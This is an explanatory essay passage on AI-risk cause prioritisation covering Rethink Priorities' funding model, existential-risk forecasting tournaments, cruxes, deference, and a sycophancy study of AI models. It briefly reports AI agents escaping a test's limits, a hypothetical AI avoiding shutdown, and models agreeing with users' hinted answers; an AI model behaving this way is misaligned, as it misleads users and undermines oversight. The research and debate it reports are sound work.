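In a second study, Arvo Muñoz Morán calculated how much a future without the catastrophe would be worth under different combinations of assumptions about how risk changes over time and how fast the value of each period grows. If the present is unusually dangerous, later centuries are safe, and value grows with the cube of time, the future is worth 110 million times as much as it would be if risk and value both stayed constant. Thorstad objects to the same assumption that risk will fall, which nobody can check by observing the present.

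### Rethink Priorities' 2026 model

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among eight other funds. Two of these work on global health, three on animal welfare, and one each on AI safety, biosecurity (mainly protection against pandemics) and nuclear weapons. By Rethink Priorities' own analysis, only about 2% of the effort that effective altruists put into prioritisation in 2025 went into comparing particular interventions across causes, while the rest went into ranking whole causes or comparing options within one. Rethink Priorities raises money for cross-cause comparisons, so it has an interest in calling them neglected, but it is hard to think of a rival model that makes the same comparisons.

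The model has four steps:

1. Researchers estimate what each fund achieves with an extra dollar, in years of human life, illness, income or animal suffering. They record the results in a grid of six time periods (0–5, 5–10, 10–20, 20–100, 100–500 and more than 500 years from now) by eight risk profiles. One profile takes the plain average of the possible results, and others discount very good outcomes or give extra weight to harm.
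2. They describe 14 worldviews. Each worldview has its own moral weights, a weight for each time period, a risk profile, and a discount for the chance that AI will undo the work of the other funds. Each also has a credence, the probability that the researchers give it, and the credences add up to 1.
3. They score every fund under every worldview.
4. They divide an assumed budget of $200 million among the funds, $2 million at a time. After each step they lower the scores of the funds that received money, to allow for diminishing returns.

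For one kind of effect, the score is:

Score = moral weight × sum over the six periods of (impact in the period × weight of the period)

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows how the model scores GiveWell's fund. The fund's lifesaving programmes have an impact of 11,706 in the first five years, then 910, 325 and 65 in the next three periods, and nothing after a century. With a moral weight of 1 and period weights of 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.7, these programmes score about 12,900. Adding reduced illness and higher incomes brings the fund's total to about 20,000.

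Since the worldviews disagree, the fourth step needs a rule for combining them. The launch version used nine rules and averaged their results, giving more weight to the rules the researchers trusted more. The revised version in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* uses six. It also separates the probability that an animal matters at all from how much it matters if it does. The difference is important to a risk-averse donor, who is gambling when helping a chicken with a 50% chance of feeling pain but not when helping one that certainly suffers half as much as a human.

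Rethink Priorities posts the current split on the fund's website and changes it as the model improves. At launch, a reader gave the share for animal welfare as 46%, which left 54% for global health and catastrophic risks together. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, didn't dispute the 46% figure in his reply. Rethink Priorities attributes the large share for animals to their enormous numbers, the low cost of helping each one, and effects that are easier to observe than a fall in extinction risk. It is less confident in how it divides money among AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons than in the rest of the split. The fund distributed more than $700,000 in its first round.

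### Why effects after 500 years matter so much

The walkthrough also scores the funds under a worldview that gives animals no weight and effects after 500 years a weight of 0.1. The table compares the plain average with a profile that discounts the best 2.5% of outcomes. The estimates date from March 2026.

| Fund | Plain average | Best outcomes discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
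| Nuclear weapons | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI safety | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

Nearly all of the biosecurity fund's score in the first column comes from the last period, where it gains about 10³² years of human life. Even if biosecurity achieved nothing in the first 500 years, the donor would have to lower the last period's weight from 0.1 to about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ for GiveWell to score as high. Nobody holds a moral view that precise, so in practice she either ignores that period or lets it determine the result. Rethink Priorities confirms that the allocation can be sensitive to any weight above zero.

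A population of eight billion on Earth would live about 10¹⁹ years in total over a billion years. A grant that gains 10³² years of life must therefore get its value from futures with vastly more people, or that last vastly longer. The model also assumes that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk falls later. Duffy acknowledges that the risk might stay flat or rise and fall repeatedly, and that the model doesn't yet allow for this.

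Rethink Priorities keeps such numbers from deciding the whole split by including worldviews that ignore them. Five of the 14 worldviews give no weight to anything more than a century away, and together they have 30% of the credence. The share for catastrophic risks therefore partly reflects how much credence the researchers chose to give those five.

Caring about the distant future also doesn't automatically favour AI safety. In the first column, the AI fund scores a tenth as much as biosecurity, so a donor with this worldview would fund work on pandemics instead. This ranking depends on how the researchers divide total extinction risk among AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and Rethink Priorities warns that small changes in those shares can redirect a lot of money.

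The second column gives the scores for a donor who distrusts the most optimistic results. Outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile count fully, and the weight then drops to 1% at the 99th percentile and to zero at the 99.9th. GiveWell's score barely changes. The other three become negative, because almost all their value came from a few very good outcomes and the chance of making things worse remains. The AI fund's score falls furthest. But this profile discounts the best outcomes while counting the worst ones fully, so the negative scores partly reflect how the researchers built it. A profile that discounted both extremes equally would be a fairer test of whether the work does harm.

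### Combining worldviews that disagree

Suppose a donor with $10 million gives 80% credence to the sceptical column and 20% to the plain average. Under one rule, the donor splits the money in proportion to credence, giving $8 million to GiveWell and $2 million to biosecurity. Under another, the donor averages each fund's scores across both views, weighted by credence, and gives everything to the fund with the highest average. Biosecurity then gets all $10 million, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still far larger than GiveWell's average score.

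On these averages, biosecurity stays ahead of GiveWell as long as the donor has at least about 4% credence in the plain average. The AI fund, which loses much more in the sceptical column, has a positive average only if her credence is above 96%, and even then it stays far behind biosecurity. The choice of column and rule can therefore decide whether the money goes to malaria or pandemics, even when every estimate of what the funds achieve stays the same.

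Rethink Priorities prefers bargaining-like rules, which give each worldview influence in proportion to its credence and prevent the whole budget from going to one worldview because it implies astronomical stakes. That seems reasonable for a fund with many donors. But the size of the stakes is the main argument for putting existential risk first, and these rules give it less weight than supporters of that priority think they should. Those supporters could fairly reply that if the stakes really are that large, it is a mistake to ignore most of the difference.

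The discount for AI matters less than one might expect. The launch version cut the value of every fund except the AI fund by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI causes a disaster or makes their work pointless. The reader who mentioned the 46% doubted that so much should go to animal welfare while AI is advancing, and asked what the cut covered. Davis answered that even a 90% cut wouldn't change the share for animals much. The larger cut would send little more to AI safety, because donors who dislike long shots would still dislike them if the alternatives got worse. It would also reduce the total for catastrophic risks, probably because it applies to pandemics and nuclear weapons too.

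### Objections to the model

Anyone can run a version of the model with Donor Compass, a free online quiz with four main questions and an advanced mode. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the launch, objects that the first question leaves out reasonable views about animals. One answer gives animals no moral weight, and the next lowest gives a shrimp 0.1% of the weight of a human. Someone who thinks welfare depends on the number of neurons would choose a value between these, about one millionth of a human's weight.

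Grilo suggests letting users choose a power to which the ratio of neurons is raised. A power of 1 gives the shrimp a weight of one millionth. A power of 0.188, which he finds fits the weights in a book by the philosopher Bob Fischer, gives it about 0.07. The two weights differ by a factor of more than 70,000, although both use the same neuron count. Rethink Priorities replied that the quiz is a simplification and that people with detailed views can use the advanced mode. This answers the objection for Grilo, who knows what he wants to enter, but a newcomer will probably assume that the quiz's answers cover the sensible options. The objection has less force against the fund, which uses a wide range of animal weights.

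He also asks why the model leaves out animals in the soil. Cage-free campaigns change how much feed hens need, and so how much land farmers use. He estimates that this change in land use affects ants and termites more than the campaigns affect the hens. Duffy answered that nobody knows whether that effect is good or bad, whereas people at least agree that the end of civilisation would be bad. That distinction is fair, but people can agree that extinction is bad and still disagree about whether a particular grant makes it less likely. In the sceptical column above, all three funds that work on preventing extinction do harm.

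Nick Laing, another commenter, worries that the research team favours some causes. He asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank the researchers' interests, and concluded that half had strongly advocated work on animal welfare and none had a special interest in global health. He argues that this could matter even if everyone is honest and competent, because the project involves perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions. Davis replied that the people on Laing's list weren't the main contributors, that the project's leader had started in global health, and that Davis had founded a global health charity. He doesn't think any organisation in effective altruism is unbiased on this question, including his own, and he publishes the assumptions so that critics can identify specific ones they think are wrong.

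Because the numbers are published, readers can change any that seem biased and see what happens. Publication helps less when the team has left out a worldview or an effect that nobody thought to include. Another reason for care is that at least five of the eight funds belong to organisations that have given grants to Rethink Priorities. Rethink Priorities discloses this and says that it makes its own estimates of what the funds achieve.

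A third complaint is that precise outputs can rest on guesses, as the figure of 10 hens per dollar does. Duffy started with two estimates for The Humane League, a charity that campaigns against cages: 11 hens per dollar from an outside evaluator and 2 from the charity itself. She multiplied the charity's figure by between 6 and 15 because it left out the benefit of ending cages sooner. She then cut the result by 70%, which she calls a rough guess, to allow for diminishing returns, and gave the two estimates equal weight. Davis reached the 40% discount for AI in a similar way, by combining his own judgment with answers from several people, including some at AI companies.

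Rethink Priorities agrees that nobody should read the split as accurate to the nearest percent, and says that many nearby splits are probably just as defensible. It publishes only one because a fund has to decide where each dollar goes. It also argues, correctly, that people who decide by intuition make the same guesses without writing them down. That is a good reason to build such a model, but it doesn't help the donor judge how far to trust the result. Rethink Priorities is still preparing the detailed sensitivity analysis that would.

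Until then, she can test the model by changing one answer at a time in Donor Compass, though this takes some patience. One user told Rethink Priorities that he and a colleague couldn't work out what 20% or 50% meant on the question about AI, and that the quiz didn't explain how his answers led to the result.

### Should one donor spread her money?

To give everything to AI safety, a donor needs only to think that it does the most good on average. Similarly, someone who can bet on only one horse should pick the best bet, even if she thinks it will probably lose. Rethink Priorities goes too far in arguing that giving everything to one cause requires extremely high confidence in its moral weights, its effects and the right attitude to risk.

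Diminishing returns aren't a reason to split a small gift either. They matter for $200 million, because the best projects run out, but $10,000 is too little to use up any fund's best projects. In the walkthrough, even $10 million all goes to one fund under a single worldview. Ordinary uncertainty about facts isn't a reason to split, because a donor who doesn't know whether $100 million would lower the risk by 0.001 or 0.0001 points can average the two and compare the result with global health.

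The better argument for splitting is that moral views may have no common scale for averaging them. Someone torn between a view on which hens matter greatly and one on which they hardly matter can't look up how to convert one view's units into the other's. If she picks a conversion, the view with the biggest numbers tends to win, as biosecurity did at 20% credence. Giving each view a share of the money avoids this, but sends some of it to places she thinks are probably not the best.

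If she does want a split, she also has to decide whether to divide her own $10,000 or try to bring everyone's giving closer to the division she favours. Suppose she wants philanthropists to spend equally on AI safety, global health and farmed animals. Farmed animals receive far less than the other two by the figures given earlier, so her whole gift should go to hen welfare. Joining a pooled fund doesn't remove this choice, because the fund is also small compared with what other donors give.

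The student has less room to diversify, since he can't easily spend 40% of each week on hens and the rest on AI. But he can work on the cause that suits his skills and give part of his salary to another.

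## What happens when opponents examine each other's case?

So far the donor has argued both sides herself, or read people who don't answer each other. In 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran two long experiments in which people who disagreed about AI argued with each other directly. The participants gave probabilities and could later revise them, but very few changed them by much.

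### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of them specialists in particular dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the organisers planned to bring the two groups together in teams and offer cash prizes, so that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to a shared answer. The prizes rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

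The first two rows of the table come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and cover all dangers together. The other rows cover AI alone and come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's 2024 report on its second experiment, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast, by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
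|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

After four months, neither side had changed the other's views much. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was. One explanation is that people look for evidence that confirms their view when their answer will never be checked. The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions about the next few years, but they couldn't reward a correct prediction of extinction because nobody would be alive to be paid.

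Some of the nearer forecasts can already be checked. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* gives the superforecasters' probability of this happening by then as 2.3%. These errors should count against sceptics whose main argument is that dangerous AI won't arrive before 2100. They count less against those who expect powerful AI but think people will control it. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the two groups often agreed about the near future while disagreeing about extinction.

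### Eight weeks with the other side

Critics of the tournament suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments about AI, or that the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The institute tested these suspicions in its second experiment, in April and May 2023, which was an adversarial collaboration, where opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

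The organisers chose 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, given good reasons and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of these 11. Because the organisers picked people for their disagreement, the size of the gap between the two groups doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

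The sceptics prepared by reading Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists. Everyone argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's positions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

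| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and they were pleased to see people taking the risk seriously. Only one gave a reason that sounds like an argument from the project, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. So even the small change in the table mostly reflects the news.

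Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. The sceptics' main points were that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The concerned group replied that nobody knows how to align powerful AI and that competition makes companies careless. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case omitted its first argument, that survival needs many things to go right. The sceptics apparently saw only their own side of the dispute over multiplying steps, which also divided Carlsmith's critics.

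Part of the gap depends on the definition. In this experiment, an "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so a future in which AI permanently ruled a billion surviving people would not have counted. When the question was instead whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group put the probability at 32% and the sceptics put it at 1%, ten times their initial estimate for existential catastrophe.

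Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human performance in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years. The sceptics thought AI's physical skills would lag behind its mental ones, and that people might build powerful AI without using it widely.

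More fundamentally, the two groups started from different precedents. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants from the extinctions of large mammals that followed the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, on their continents. The concerned participants also trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did. One commenter suggested that people with their position have to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history must explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when a position requires them.

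Opponents in other fields can be just as stubborn. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely gave up a theory, but they often learned where it held and where their opponent's did. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, which people arguing about the year 2100 can't do.

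### Which questions could narrow the gap?

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. They made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of four. The table gives median answers for six. In each cell, the first figure is the chance of the event, and the second is the chance of an existential catastrophe if the event happens.

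| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid being switched off | 25%, then 25% | 1%, then 1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers, including Nanda, Ngo and Soares, halve their estimates of the risk | 20%, then 6% | 3%, then 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30%, then 28% | 5%, then 1% |
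| Experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in principle | 5%, then 2% | 5%, then 0.1% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5%, then 40% | 2%, then 0.2% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25%, then 25% | 10%, then 0.1% |

An agreed solution to alignment would nearly end the concerned group's worry but wouldn't change the sceptics' views. Economic growth wouldn't change the views of the median member of either group. For both groups, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

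The METR question did most to bring the groups together, mainly because the concerned group will worry a little less if evaluators find nothing by the end of 2030. A "yes" would make the median sceptic ten times as worried, but sceptics gave it only a 1% chance. The question is still open in late 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped the limits of a test, but a "yes" requires an evaluator to conclude that AI has all three abilities outside the laboratory.

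For the typical pair of opponents, the answer would shrink the disagreement by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. No single question is likely to shrink it much more. One reason is that someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or above, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Several answers together might shrink the disagreement further, but the organisers didn't ask about combinations.

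### How much is a crux worth?

An event is a poor crux if it would hardly change anyone's mind or if it, even a dramatic one, almost certainly won't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore weight each change of belief by its probability. In their example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If it does, she will raise her estimate of the risk to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%.

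She can first check that these numbers are consistent. The two later estimates, weighted by their chances, should average out to her present one, and 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% is about 20%. If her estimate would go up whatever happened, she should raise it today. The average size of the change, up or down, is 0.35 × 8 points + 0.65 × 4.3 points, or about 5.6 points.

Rosenberg and colleagues use logarithms instead of plain percentage points, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than one from 15% to 18%. If *p* is the present estimate and *q* the later one, the size of a change is

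*D*(*q*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

and the value of the crux is the average of *D* over the two answers, weighted by their probabilities. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's crux is worth 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217, so her crux gives her about 2% of what a perfect oracle could. That made it comparable to the better questions in the study.

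We can measure how far a crux would bring two people together by comparing the gap between them now with the gap they should expect once the crux is resolved. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9%. If METR reported the dangerous abilities, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so they would disagree more. If it didn't, Blake would hardly move and Yael would fall to 19.4%, so they would disagree less. Since both thought METR was more likely not to report them, they should expect to end up slightly closer.

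A crux can be valuable in this sense and still be useless to a donor. The participants spent eight weeks on the size of the risk, but AI safety's ranking as a priority depends just as much on whether anyone can reduce that risk. A sceptic who thinks AI safety work can remove a large enough share of a small risk should still fund it, and many of the sceptics called their own estimates of the risk worryingly high. A concerned participant who thinks the work achieves nothing shouldn't fund it.

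### Finding a shared crux

In double crux, a technique Sabien described with the example of school dress codes, two people look for a belief that would change both their minds. If the donor favours the AI safety fund and a friend of hers gives to malaria charities, they could proceed as follows.

1. *Agree on a precise disagreement.* "AI matters more than malaria" is too vague. They settle on whether her next $10,000 would do more good in the fund than on bednets.
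2. *List cruxes separately.* She writes that the fund pays for useful research that nobody else would fund. He writes that the risk is tiny and that safety research doesn't influence AI companies.
3. *Look for an overlap.* The size of the risk isn't a shared crux, because she would still choose the fund if the risk were 1%. But both would reconsider if they learned whether companies use the research.
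4. *Imagine each answer.* He pictures a list of companies that use it and asks himself whether he would really give to the fund. If he would still buy bednets because he hates to gamble with donations, they have found his real crux, and it is about risk.
5. *Agree on a test.* They pick ten of the fund's older grants and ask engineers at AI companies whether anyone uses the results. Three or more count as a yes.
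6. *Go deeper if they can't test it.* They then ask what each believes about the companies, and look for a shared crux there.

They should set the threshold before they see the answers, or each will be tempted to find that the result supports their own side.

The donor can also work out how much the test is worth to her. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her gift to the fund would do as much good as saving four lives if the answer is yes and one life if it is no, while giving to bednets would save two. She thinks a yes is 40% likely, so the fund's expected value is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 lives, and she would choose it without the test. With the test, she can switch to bednets after a no, which raises the expected value to 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 lives. The test is worth 0.6 of a life to her, as much as another $3,000 spent on bednets. It is worth 0.3 of a life to her friend, who thinks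 a yes is only 15% likely. A question has no value for this decision if its answer wouldn't change where either of them gives, however much it changed their view of AI.

### Arguing in front of an audience

Speakers in a public debate, by contrast, are trying to persuade the audience, so they have little reason to admit doubts. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, hosted a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against. The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. The side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though most of the audience still disagreed with them. The three-point change is a net figure, so many more people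 may have switched sides in both directions. The yes-or-no vote also couldn't record a change in confidence that didn't change someone's vote, such as going from 5% to 40% sure that the motion was true.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how audience members' estimates of the risk changed at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk on why superhuman AI would threaten extinction, and Kestin, a physicist, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising common objections. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk, assuming AI companies go largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered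 them.

Kestin and Soares point out that people chose to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and may have felt pressure to agree. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the study. They take the newcomers' greater confidence afterwards as a sign of greater clarity, but in the experiments on explanation described earlier, people also became more confident after considering only one side. Kestin raised objections without defending a rival view. A second event where a sceptic gave the talk would show how much the results depend on who speaks first and longest.

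The Effective Altruism Forum's debate weeks give people more time. Users mark on a line how much they agree with a statement, read and write posts about it, and can change their position during the week. In October 2024 the statement was that an extra $100 million would be better spent on animal welfare than on global health. It specifies an amount and an alternative, so an individual donor can act on her answer. In March 2025 users debated whether it is better, at the margin, to reduce the chance of extinction or to improve the futures in which humanity survives. One objection to topics like this is that they don't affect decisions, since much AI safety work might do both and someone who changes her position may have no reason to change her grants. The objection is weaker for a large funder choosing between programmes, but an individual donor could reasonably skip that debate.

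### Are the sceptics just unfamiliar with the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that many who were highly skilled in machine learning knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. Those who knew least were also the least worried. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the survey found two camps of experts, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't.

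The survey can't show that reading more would make sceptics worry about AI, because people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to study it, and those who find it silly stop early. The institute's sceptics did the reading, talked to specialists for eight weeks and moved from 0.10% to 0.12%. But they had all started with low estimates, and the newcomers at Harvard moved a good deal in an hour. Explaining the arguments may therefore persuade many people who haven't formed a view but few who have. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign AI experts to study either the safety literature or its critics, then ask both groups for their estimates again some months later.

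## How far should you rely on other people, or on an AI model?

The student could save himself a lot of writing by adopting the view of somebody who has studied AI for ten years. On most subjects, sensible people do just that. Nanda hasn't thought much about biosecurity, for example, and happily defers on it to people like the researcher Greg Lewis. Yet newcomers to AI safety often hear that they must form an inside view, and Nanda lists four reasons for doing so:

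- Your own view might be more accurate, especially if you would otherwise trust the wrong people.
- Independent thinkers notice mistakes that everybody else in a community has missed.
- It is hard to work for years on something you don't believe in.
- Researchers make many small decisions every day, and they make them better if they understand why the work matters.

Nanda cares most about motivation, then about research quality and impact equally, and much less about community health, which he thinks deserves at most 5% of his effort. Accuracy doesn't persuade him much, because he can easily find people who are smarter and have thought about a problem for longer. He says the importance of motivation varies from person to person. It also varies with the decision. Motivation and research quality matter a great deal to a student choosing ten years of work but hardly at all to a donor who needs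 five minutes to transfer $10,000, so the donor can defer more than the student.

### The argument for trusting others more than yourself

Lewis defends a stronger position, epistemic modesty. He argues that on nearly every question, you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any other person who is equally well placed to judge. Suppose two people know trees equally well, and one is 80% sure that a tree is an oak while the other is 40% sure. An onlooker with no other information would say 60%. Lewis thinks both of them should say 60% too, since neither has reason to think the other made the mistake. Averaging helps more in larger groups, since the average of 100 independent estimates typically has a tenth of the error of a single one.

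When other people know more than you, you should move most of the way to their view. A newcomer's clever argument is weak evidence, because the experts have usually heard it. Students in their first economics course learn an argument that a minimum wage must harm low-paid workers, but economists know that argument and still disagree about minimum wages. Someone who finds a seemingly decisive argument about AI on their second evening of reading, for either side, is probably in the same position. Lewis suggests making a new argument public and seeing whether the experts change their minds.

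Lewis admits that few of the philosophers who study disagreement accept such a strong form of modesty, so a modest person should apparently abandon it. A more practical difficulty is deciding whom to trust. Nanda points out that most of the world thinks AI safety is nonsense. Specialists in AI risk mostly disagree, but that may partly reflect who chooses to specialise in it. The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration still differed by a factor of more than 100 after eight weeks. If the student picks his experts by how reasonable they sound, he is still relying on his own judgement.

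Nanda suggests asking whether the experts would find out if they were wrong. He is more comfortable disagreeing with moral philosophers than with mathematicians, who learn whether their proofs work. By this test, the donor should trust an experienced grantmaker on whether a research team will finish its project, because the grantmaker has seen many teams succeed or fail. She should trust the grantmaker less on how much the project lowers the risk of catastrophe, and she has little reason to defer to the grantmaker on how much a hen's welfare matters.

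### How one opinion becomes three

Deference also harms other people. In an information cascade, people count each other's borrowed beliefs as new evidence. Suppose that Anna, Ben and Clara, three members of a reading group, estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Anna speaks first. Ben averages her figure with his own and shares the result. Clara then averages her own figure with the two she has heard, which counts Anna's estimate twice because Ben's figure already includes it.

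| | Own estimate | What they tell the group |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% | 30% |
| Ben | 6% | 18% |
| Clara | 6% | 18% |
| Average | 14% | 22% |

A student who joins a week later hears the figures in the second column. Anna's opinion has two thirds of the weight in the 22%, instead of one third, because Ben and Clara each passed on part of it. He will also think the group roughly agrees, although Ben and Clara would each put the risk at a fifth of Anna's figure if they had never met her.

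Ben was right to take Anna seriously, and 18% is an honest statement of what he believes. His mistake was to report it without saying how much came from her. Nanda avoids this by separating what he believes by his own lights from what he believes all things considered, which includes other people's views. Ben could have said "6% by my own lights, 18% all things considered". If all three had done this, they could have averaged their first numbers.

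A commenter on Lewis's essay, *in defence of epistemic modesty*, reports an unpublished simulation of the same problem. People estimate the weight of a cow one after another, and each announces

Guess = *D* × (average of the guesses so far) + (1 − *D*) × (own observation)

where *D* is the degree of deference. The higher *D* is, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight. The formula shows why. With no deference, only 1% of the first person's error remains in the average after 100 guesses. If *D* is 50%, then 11% of it remains, and if *D* is 90%, 66% remains.

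So the written case should contain the student's own view, since that is what other people can learn from, and his decision can follow the all-things-considered view. Nanda himself tries hard to form his own views but defers a lot when he makes big decisions.

### Two people who describe how they decided

People rarely keep the two views so separate. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, a data scientist describes finding that friends were deferring to her when she had no view to offer. One of them had begun to take the risk less seriously because she knew about AI and didn't seem to think it was important.

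She also asked people around her what they had read before they became convinced of AI risk. The most common answer was that they had always thought it was important and had started reading for that reason. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the reading is convincing. She later found three people on a course who had worked in machine learning before they took up AI safety. All three said that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had deeply influenced them, whereas it had made her take the risk less seriously.

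She noticed that in discussions she took on a persona that AI safety enthusiasts would like, and that only the persona's opinions ever changed. Either conclusion would also be hard to accept. If the danger was real, nearly everyone who had taught her about AI was wrong, and if it wasn't, she might have to leave a movement she loved. She finally asked her friends whether they would still be her friends if she gave up on the question and treated AI safety as unimportant. They said they would, and that it wouldn't surprise them much.

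Wise (2022), in *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization*, describes changing her mind about AI risk. When she first read about it in 2011, she was committed to global health and didn't want another cause competing for the money. She didn't understand what MIRI was doing, and the people who worried about AI all seemed to be "California tech guys". Six years later, a friend who had once worked at an early version of MIRI became alarmed after talking to old friends from that time. The friend was a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit who also gave to charity, and Wise saw her as one of her own people. Wise began to take the danger seriously. Having children also made her want more strongly for them to live long lives, and she had noticed that the world seemed worse to her when she was depressed.

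Wise concludes that a person's subculture is little evidence of whether they are right. In 2024 a reader objected that her story shows the opposite, because a friend's appeal had moved her and the arguments hadn't. Wise agreed with his description and replied that people do choose, for arbitrary reasons, which arguments to examine. The friend had relevant experience, so trusting her wasn't foolish. But the friend's alarm came from other people in the same circle, and Wise could easily have mistaken it for an independent opinion.

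Both stories suggest that a written case should note who first made the argument seem worth considering, though neither is evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Wise now thinks her annoyance at "AI people" should have warned her that group identity was driving her thinking. The student could ask himself which cause's supporters annoy him most, and read their best essay first.

### Asking an AI model to argue the other side

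An AI model seems to avoid some of these problems, because it can draw on more text than any friend has read and the student needn't worry about losing its respect. But models tend to agree with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured this in six models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. One of their three sets of material consisted of 500 contentious questions, such as whether video games make children smarter. They added a hint to each question that the answer was yes, or a hint that it was no, without any new evidence. Their score is the base-10 logarithm of

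(share of "yes" answers after a hint towards yes) ÷ (share of "yes" answers after a hint towards no)

A score of 0 means the hint made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model answered "yes" ten times as often when the hint favoured that answer. On the contentious questions, Llama and Google's Gemma 3 averaged about 0.65, which means they answered "yes" four to five times as often. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned slightly against the hints, which isn't much better for someone who wants an answer that doesn't depend on them.

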